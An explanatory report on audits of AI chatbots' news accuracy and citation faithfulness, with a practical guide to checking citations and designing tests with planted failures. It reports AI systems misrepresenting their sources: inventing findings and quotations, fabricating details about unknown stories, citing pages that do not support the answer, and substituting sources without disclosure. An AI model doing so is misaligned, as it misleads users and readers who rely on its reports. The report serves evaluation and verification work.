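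Almost three-quarters of the errors came from problems finding the right source. Misreading caused errors in 166 of 12,600 responses (1.3%). The multiple-choice format may have kept this number low, because a model that only partly understood an article could still recognize the right answer among the options.

The line between search errors and model errors is less clear than it looks in the table. The model usually writes the search query and chooses which results to rely on, so a bad search can be the model's fault. Three language models voted on the cause of each error, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. For 9%, each model chose a different cause, and a fixed rule decided which one to record.

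Most citation checks would miss the second category too. If the model answers that 10% of merchant mariners are Indian and cites the industry site, the link works and the page supports the sentence, so the answer would do well on both citation recall and precision. The answer may even be right, since Suzgun and colleagues scored it against the BBC article rather than the best available evidence.

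The audit compared how often the chatbots cited anything, but did not check whether the cited pages supported the answers. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its responses but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 85% and ranked third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship between how often a chatbot gives links and how accurate it is.

Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini almost never did, even though every question came from a BBC article. The BBC disallows AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over scraping, so Suzgun and colleagues think the difference reflects compliance with its restrictions as much as search quality. The chatbots that never cited the BBC found most of the facts in other sources.

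Turning off search lowered the models' accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. They still answered 51% to 61% correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing, because they knew the background to many stories and could make informed guesses.

### When the question contains an error

Suzgun and colleagues also took a set of English questions and changed one fact in each. In one example, an article had reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025. The altered question asked for the percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation". The options included 53% and "insufficient information to answer".

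| Model | Flagged the error | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On unaltered questions, these four models scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5's 19% is close to the 17% expected from random guessing among six options.

Grok 4 flagged fewer of the errors in the questions than Gemini 3 Pro but gave more correct answers. Suzgun and colleagues credit Grok's search with recovering the true facts, but they also count an answer in this test as correct only if the model abstains. Search could still explain the result if Grok often abstained because it found no source for the question as worded, without noticing the error. Claude often noticed the error but still chose one of the misleading options.

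The set was small, with 100 questions per model from four days of news, and the researchers designed the alterations to mislead. They regard the results as a test of the models' limits, not an estimate of everyday performance. But users also ask questions with mistaken assumptions, and the reporter's question about what the auditor found may be one of them.

A later test had a much better result. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026)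 reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Newer models may explain part of the improvement, but the questions also differed. Journalists and fact-checkers often correct propaganda that has already spread, and a search can find those corrections, but no one has published a correction of an error that a researcher has just put into a question.

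### Canadian news with and without search

Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, studied whether AI models credit the journalism they draw on. The McGill University researchers asked the models about 2,267 Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026, in English and French. They used a cheaper and a more capable model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with web search turned off.

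When a story was older than the model's training cutoff, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge of it. Of these, 92% named no source. The 92% figure reflects missing credit more than citation errors, because an outlet named from memory would often be a guess. The knowledge could also have come from wire services or Wikipedia rather than Canadian newspapers.

Stories from after the cutoff tested the models' honesty, because the models could not have learned about them in training. OpenAI's cheaper model gave a substantive answer to 72% of these, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. Asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which began when a water main broke, it described flash floods and overwhelmed storm drains. Anthropic's cheaper model gave substantive answers to only 7%. OpenAI's more capable model did so for 24%, so this kind of invention was much less common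 than in OpenAI's cheaper model.

In a companion test, Bridgman and Owen turned search on for the four cheaper models and asked about the topics of 140 articles from February 2026, without mentioning the outlets or requesting sources. Just over half the responses linked to a Canadian news site, ranging from 29% for ChatGPT to 69% for Gemini. But the models named the outlet that had published the article in only 1% to 16% of responses. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, this rose to between 74% and 97%.

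Paywalls made little difference to whether the responses covered an article's distinctive reporting. They covered some of it for 64% of paywalled articles, usually because another outlet had a free version, and for 70% of free ones. In a small check of the consumer apps, Claude credited *Toronto Life* with facts that the *Toronto Star* had reported about a cancelled condo project. A reader who followed that link would find support for the claim but wouldn't reach the newspaper that did the reporting.

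Of the responses that covered an article's distinctive reporting, 51% differed from the article in some way. Bridgman and Owen caution that this isn't an error rate, since a response that accurately summarized another outlet's report would count as different. This measure was also one of their least reliable, since the two language models that graded the responses agreed only moderately.

### Real sources of poor quality

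In September 2026, NewsGuard checked 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political group, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The same month, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots pass on content from sanctioned Russian state media, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

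A citation to such a site can pass all checks that the page exists and supports the claim. The broadcasters had found the same problem in 2025. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site when asked why Ukraine's president doesn't wear suits. According to Czech Radio, the army's secret service had designated that site as spreading Russian disinformation.

*NewsBench* (2026) scores the quality of cited sources automatically. A language model sorts each source into one of six types, from primary documents to informal content, and flags state-controlled media. A fixed formula converts these labels to a score from 0 to 100, leaving out answers that cite nothing. Applied to Gemini in 2025, the formula might have excluded the 42% of answers without links to specific content and scored only the better-sourced remainder.

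### Why the headline rates differ

| Audit | Task | What counts against the system | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, February 2025 | Identify the article behind an excerpt | Wrong article, publisher or address | Researchers | Over 60% wrong |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | Answer audience questions | A significant issue on any of several criteria | Journalists | 45% with an issue |
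| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Choose one of five answers | A choice that differs from the BBC article | Software | 12% wrong |
| Bridgman and Owen, February 2026 | Answer from memory | No source named | Language models | 92% of informed answers |

The same answer can pass one audit and fail another. Suzgun and colleagues would count a correct answer without a link as correct, while the broadcasters' journalists could mark it as a significant sourcing issue. The answer about merchant mariners would pass the journalists' sourcing check because the cited page supports it, but Suzgun and colleagues would count it as wrong because the BBC article gives another number.

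Google's results improved with each test that included search. Gemini gave one completely correct answer in the Tow Center's test, had significant issues in 76% of its answers in the broadcasters' test, and chose the right option in about 95% of cases in February 2026. The models changed over that year, but the tasks also became easier, and no audit tested the newer models on the older task. The BBC's two rounds are the only direct comparison over time, and they ended in June 2025. All four audits predate the models of late 2026.

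The results also depend on who grades the answers. Journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) found notable flaws in 53% of the answers they graded, compared with 45% across all the broadcasters, and problems with factual accuracy in 29%, compared with 20%, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. DW's journalists may have been stricter than the others, or the answers they received may have been worse. The broadcasters were also grading companies that they want regulators to control more closely. Automated grading avoids that conflict of interest, and it can be very consistent on questions with a short, definite answer. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options, three language models from different companies graded the responses and all agreed on 805 of 850.

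## How to check the citations in an AI-assisted report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. It had 45 citations, all for short case studies of companies around the world. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, only five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 loosely matched a real source but had a paraphrased title, a wrong author or a wrong date, and the other 12 were too vague to trace.

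GPTZero sells a tool that looks for invented citations, so it had an interest in the result. But the *Financial Times* verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. The Swiss bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed what KPMG had written about them. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool wrote the citations, because a person wouldn't paraphrase nearly every title. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed.

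The citations had no web addresses, so a link checker would have had nothing to test. Searching for the exact titles would have exposed 40 of the 45, but not the more serious problem in the case studies. GPTZero compared 33 citations with their most likely sources. Twelve sources supported the claim, seven supported part of it, and 14 didn't support it. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. For example, KPMG described AI agents at the Japanese railway company JR East and cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI, an error that someone could notice only by reading the press release.

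### Checking one answer, step by step

In another version of the five-sentence answer about the bus contracts, the citations are slightly different. The first sentence, that the auditor has begun to look into the contracts, cites the local newspaper and a national news portal. The fourth, that the city overpaid by 12%, cites the audit. The last, about an audit in 2019, still has no citation.

The reporter starts by listing the claims, one fact in each, so the sentence about cost and expiry becomes two claims. The reporter may spot contradictions in the list before opening any source. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* describes a report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. The report's summary valued the global market in loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30–50% of the points unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

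Each claim should keep its attribution when it is checked. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes an automated checker that removes attributions, turning "Smith found that exercise reduces risk" into "Exercise reduces risk". In the bus answer, this would leave only "The city overpaid by 12%", which a newspaper column by an angry politician could support even if the auditor made no such finding.

The reporter then opens each source, starting with those for the most important claims, and checks that it is the document cited. The link to the audit leads to a login form, so the reporter can't yet tell whether the 12% is correct. The auditor's office may be willing to send a copy. If the list of links is long, a tool such as urlhealth can find the dead ones first. If a citation has no link, the reporter can search for its exact title. The checker in *CiteCheck* (2026) sorts the results of such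 searches into exact matches, real papers with some wrong details, and references that match nothing. Wrong details only need correcting, but a claim whose source doesn't exist needs a new source or has to be removed.

After finding the right text, the reporter saves a dated copy. Saving a page from its address, without looking at it, could capture only a login form. A copy also helps settle later disputes. For example, GPTZero thought KPMG's user numbers for the health company Doctolib dated from 2022, and Doctolib now gives higher ones. A saved copy would show whether KPMG used an old figure or the page has changed since.

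The next task is to find the passage that supports the claim. In April 2026, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the study didn't look at memory and that the figure appears nowhere in it. Searching the paper for "27%" would have exposed the error in seconds. Illingworth now asks the model to quote the exact sentence that supports each claim, but he warns that it can invent the quotation too, so the reader still has to find that sentence in the source.

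With the passage in view, the reporter compares names, dates, figures and quotations. KPMG's errors show what to look for:

- A wrong name: KPMG credited the Austrian electricity company Verbund with AI agents that manage household appliances. The source is about Verbund's investment in a Swedish startup, Qurrent, whose product serves businesses.
- A word with two meanings: KPMG cited a page about the telecoms company KPN for its use of AI agents, but the "agents" on that page are people.

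It also matters whether the source supports a claim as strong as the one in the report. Illingworth finds that current models rarely give him nonexistent references but often overstate the findings of real ones, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause.

The source's date matters in the bus answer because the newspaper article came out before the audit was finished. The sentence saying that the auditor has begun to look into the contracts matches the article but is out of date.

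The reporter also traces copies to the original. The portal's article is a copy of the newspaper's, so the first claim has one source instead of two. Figures can spread in the same way. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, and trade publications repeated it. The only source given is "KPMG research", but in KPMG's survey of chief executives from the same month, the figure for a similar statement is 71%.

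Finally, if the system keeps a log, the reporter compares the citations with the pages the system opened. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the sources displayed with an answer as a complete record of what the system retrieved, so they can't replace the log. A log with the returned text is much better than a list of addresses, because the reporter can search it for "12%". If the figure isn't there, the system didn't copy it from anything it retrieved, but it could have calculated it from other numbers, so the reporter checks those too.

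| Claim | What the reporter finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has begun to look into the contracts | The newspaper supports it, but the audit is now finished | Update it and drop the portal |
| They cost $40 million a year | The city budget gives the figure | Keep |
| They expire in 2028 | The transit agency gives the date | Keep |
| Three companies run the buses | The transit agency names three | Keep |
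| The auditor found that the city overpaid by 12% | A login form, and no "12%" in the log | Remove unless the audit confirms it |
| The last audit was in 2019 | No citation | Find a source or remove |

### Tests with planted failures

Checking an answer doesn't show how the system will behave next time. To find out, a tester can cause a failure on purpose, as OpenAI did when it broke its models' browsing tools. *MuninAI* (2026) applies the idea to a research system by withholding the documents and testing whether the system declines to answer or makes something up. The three tests below need only a small website that the tester controls.

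The simplest test uses an address that never existed, such as "harbor-audit-2024.pdf" on the tester's own site. The tester asks the system to summarize the document. It passes if it reports that it couldn't open the page, and fails if it describes the contents. A failure shows that the system makes up text from the words in an address, as ChatGPT did in 2023. The tester should run the test twice, first with a 404 error and then with an apology page that the server sends with a success code. A system that fails only the second time can report an error message but doesn't notice when a page lacks the right text.

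For the blocked page, the tester puts a real document behind a login and leaves its title and a short introduction public. The document contains a made-up figure that appears nowhere else, say 17.3%. If the tester asks for the figure, there are four likely outcomes:

- The system says that it couldn't read the document, which is a pass.
- It gives a different figure, which is a fabrication.
- It answers from the introduction and cites the document without mentioning the login, which is an undisclosed substitution.
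- It answers 17.3%, which means that the block didn't work and the test is void.

The third test checks whether the system uses the page at all. The tester picks a fact that the model gets right without searching, such as Claude Shannon's birth in 1916, and publishes a short biography that gives 1918. The tester then asks when Shannon was born according to that page. The system passes if it answers 1918, and does even better if it adds that other sources give 1916. It fails if it answers 1916 and cites the altered page, because that citation is unfaithful. The tester should also ask the question without "according to that page". In that case, 1916 is a good answer as long as the system doesn't cite the altered page for it.

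Each test needs a control, an ordinary page on the same site that the system should be able to read. Otherwise a system that refuses everything would pass the first two tests. Each test also needs repeating, because a system can fail in one run and pass in the next, as happened in Bronder's experiment. Even 20 passes in a row give limited reassurance, because a system that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 20.

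### What the scores of automated checkers mean

Software can take over some of the checking, but the scores that developers publish measure quite different things.

| Checker | Published score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% on generated cases, 95% on real ones | References correctly sorted into real and fake |
| SemanticCite | 84% | Closeness to another model's verdicts on support, with part credit |
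| CiteGuard | 68%, against 69% for people | Excerpts for which it found the missing reference |

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that looks up each reference and compares its title, authors and other details with the published record. It labels a reference fake if the work doesn't exist or if these details don't match. It doesn't check whether the work supports the claim it is cited for.

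The real cases came from actual manuscripts, and only 467 of those 3,356 references were fake. A program that accepted every reference would have scored 86%, so CiteAudit's 95% is less impressive than it sounds. CiteAudit caught 444 of the fakes and missed 23, but it also flagged 149 genuine references, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

Asking a general chatbot to check references worked much worse. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged no genuine references in the generated cases, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real set. Shi and colleagues looked into such results and found that chatbots didn't reliably search even when told to. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but in the real set it caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 47% of the genuine references. Shi and colleagues were testing a competitor, and GPTZero defines a flawed citation differently, but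 the gap is large enough to justify distrusting any developer's own figure.

Outside testers also found many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* compares five free tools on 104 references, 33 of them problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker had fewer false alarms than most, with 20, but missed 15 bad references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026, *HalluCiteChecker*) designed it to run offline on a laptop within seconds, so it can match references only to papers in its local databases. For every tool, roughly half or more of the flags were wrong. Some errors occurred before any search began, when a tool misread the reference list in a PDF.

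SemanticCite does address support. It retrieves passages from the cited document and labels the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. On 112 test cases, its best versions chose the expected label about 66% of the time. The 84% comes from a score that gives part credit for near misses:

```
weighted accuracy = 1 − total distance between labels / (3 × number of cases)
```

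The labels count as 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the order above, so a checker loses two points for calling a supported claim "unsupported" and three for calling it "uncertain". That is a strange incentive for a tool meant to send doubtful cases to a person. The expected labels also came from GPT-4.1, so both percentages measure agreement with a model, not with human readers.

When the full text isn't available, SemanticCite uses the abstract instead, and Haan considers this the main obstacle to better accuracy. The checker may then be missing the same information as the system it is checking. For the bus audit, both would have the title and an introduction but not the findings.

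CiteGuard's near-human score is for finding missing citations. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested it on 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed, and it had to identify the missing paper. Any other paper counted as wrong, even if it was suitable, which partly explains why people scored only 69%. The result shows that CiteGuard can suggest sources in this field about as well as people can, but it is weak evidence of how well CiteGuard would judge a citation that is already there.

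Choi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge of existing citations. It accepted only 16–17% of correct citations when it saw the abstract, and 36–38% when it saw the full text. Newer models may well be better at this, but a user should test any model on some citations known to be good before relying on its rejections.

### What a citation score should reward

Someone who checks only whether a source supports the sentence can miss that the source was a bad choice. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about inertia that cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the statement, but the system had also retrieved a better source. The researchers therefore judge each citation against everything the system retrieved. Raters mark citations that are misleading, redundant or of poor quality, note where evidence is missing or a more credible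 source was available, then give a score from 1 to 5. Scores from an automatic version of this method had a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, compared with 0.41 for a standard measure that checks only for support.

For the bus answer, this approach would favor the newspaper over the portal's copy and count the second link as redundant. But a reader would need the full set of retrieved documents, which most products don't display. The approach also doesn't score statements it treats as needing no retrieved source, including repetitions of the question and facts that come purely from the model's memory. If the model recalled the 2019 audit from training, the missing citation wouldn't lower the score, even though the reporter has no way to verify the date. Admissions such as "I couldn't open the audit" aren't scored either.

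### How many citations to check

A reader with a long report may have time for only a sample. Suppose the report has 1,000 citations, the reader checks 100 chosen at random, and eight are bad. The best estimate is that 8% of all the citations are bad, but another sample would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small percentages, gives the plausible range:

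```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the share of bad citations in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.08 and n = 100, the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, so the report could contain anywhere from about 40 to 150 bad citations. Checking 400 citations and finding the same share would narrow the interval to about 6–11%.

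The formula assumes a random sample. In KPMG's report, four of the five accurate citations were among numbers 32 to 40. A reader who checked only those nine would have found 44% accurate, compared with 11% in the whole report. Even a random sample can't show whether a particular citation outside it is accurate, so the citations for the most important claims all need checking.

An alternative is to run an automated checker on all 1,000 citations. Suppose 5% of them are bad, and the checker catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

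| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good citations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are right, even though the checker correctly classifies 90% of good citations and 90% of bad ones. Good citations are so much more common that the 10% it wrongly flags outnumber the bad ones it catches. The checker is still useful, because the reader has 140 citations to examine instead of 1,000, and only 0.6% of the rest are bad. But deleting everything it flagged would remove 95 good citations.

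These results depend heavily on how many citations are bad. If 20% were bad, 180 of 260 flags would be right, but 20 bad citations would get through. The 5% figure may be too low for errors of support, since Haan cites an average of 25% even for prestigious science journals. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If RefChecker performed as it did on the 104 references, it would flag about 530 of the 1,000 citations, and fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

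### How often readers check, and what it costs

Most readers don't open the sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The true rate for cited sources is probably a little higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and only the next page a person visited, and many searches don't need checking.

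People rarely check citations, even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The click rate on references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. The students were still satisfied with most systems, typically rating them above 4 out of 5. The study is small, but a lack of reasons to check probably doesn't explain the low click rates.

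Surveys find much higher rates of clicking. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often click the links. Among people who use chatbots for news, the figure was 42% in 2026, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. These are shares of people, while Chapekis and colleagues counted visits, and chatbot users may differ from people who search on Google. But if a third of people clicked often, the recorded rate should have been far above 1%, so people probably overestimate how much they check.

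Illingworth needs about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. At two minutes each, the 140 flagged citations would take less than five hours, and all 1,000 would take 33. Illingworth's readers object that checking cancels out the time AI saved them. That may be true of a quick answer with a dozen citations, but less so of a report that would have taken weeks to research by hand. Two minutes is also enough only if the source is easy to find. KPMG's 45 citations would have taken an hour and a half at that rate, but GPTZero found that, without addresses or correct titles, matching them to a source could take extensive detective work.
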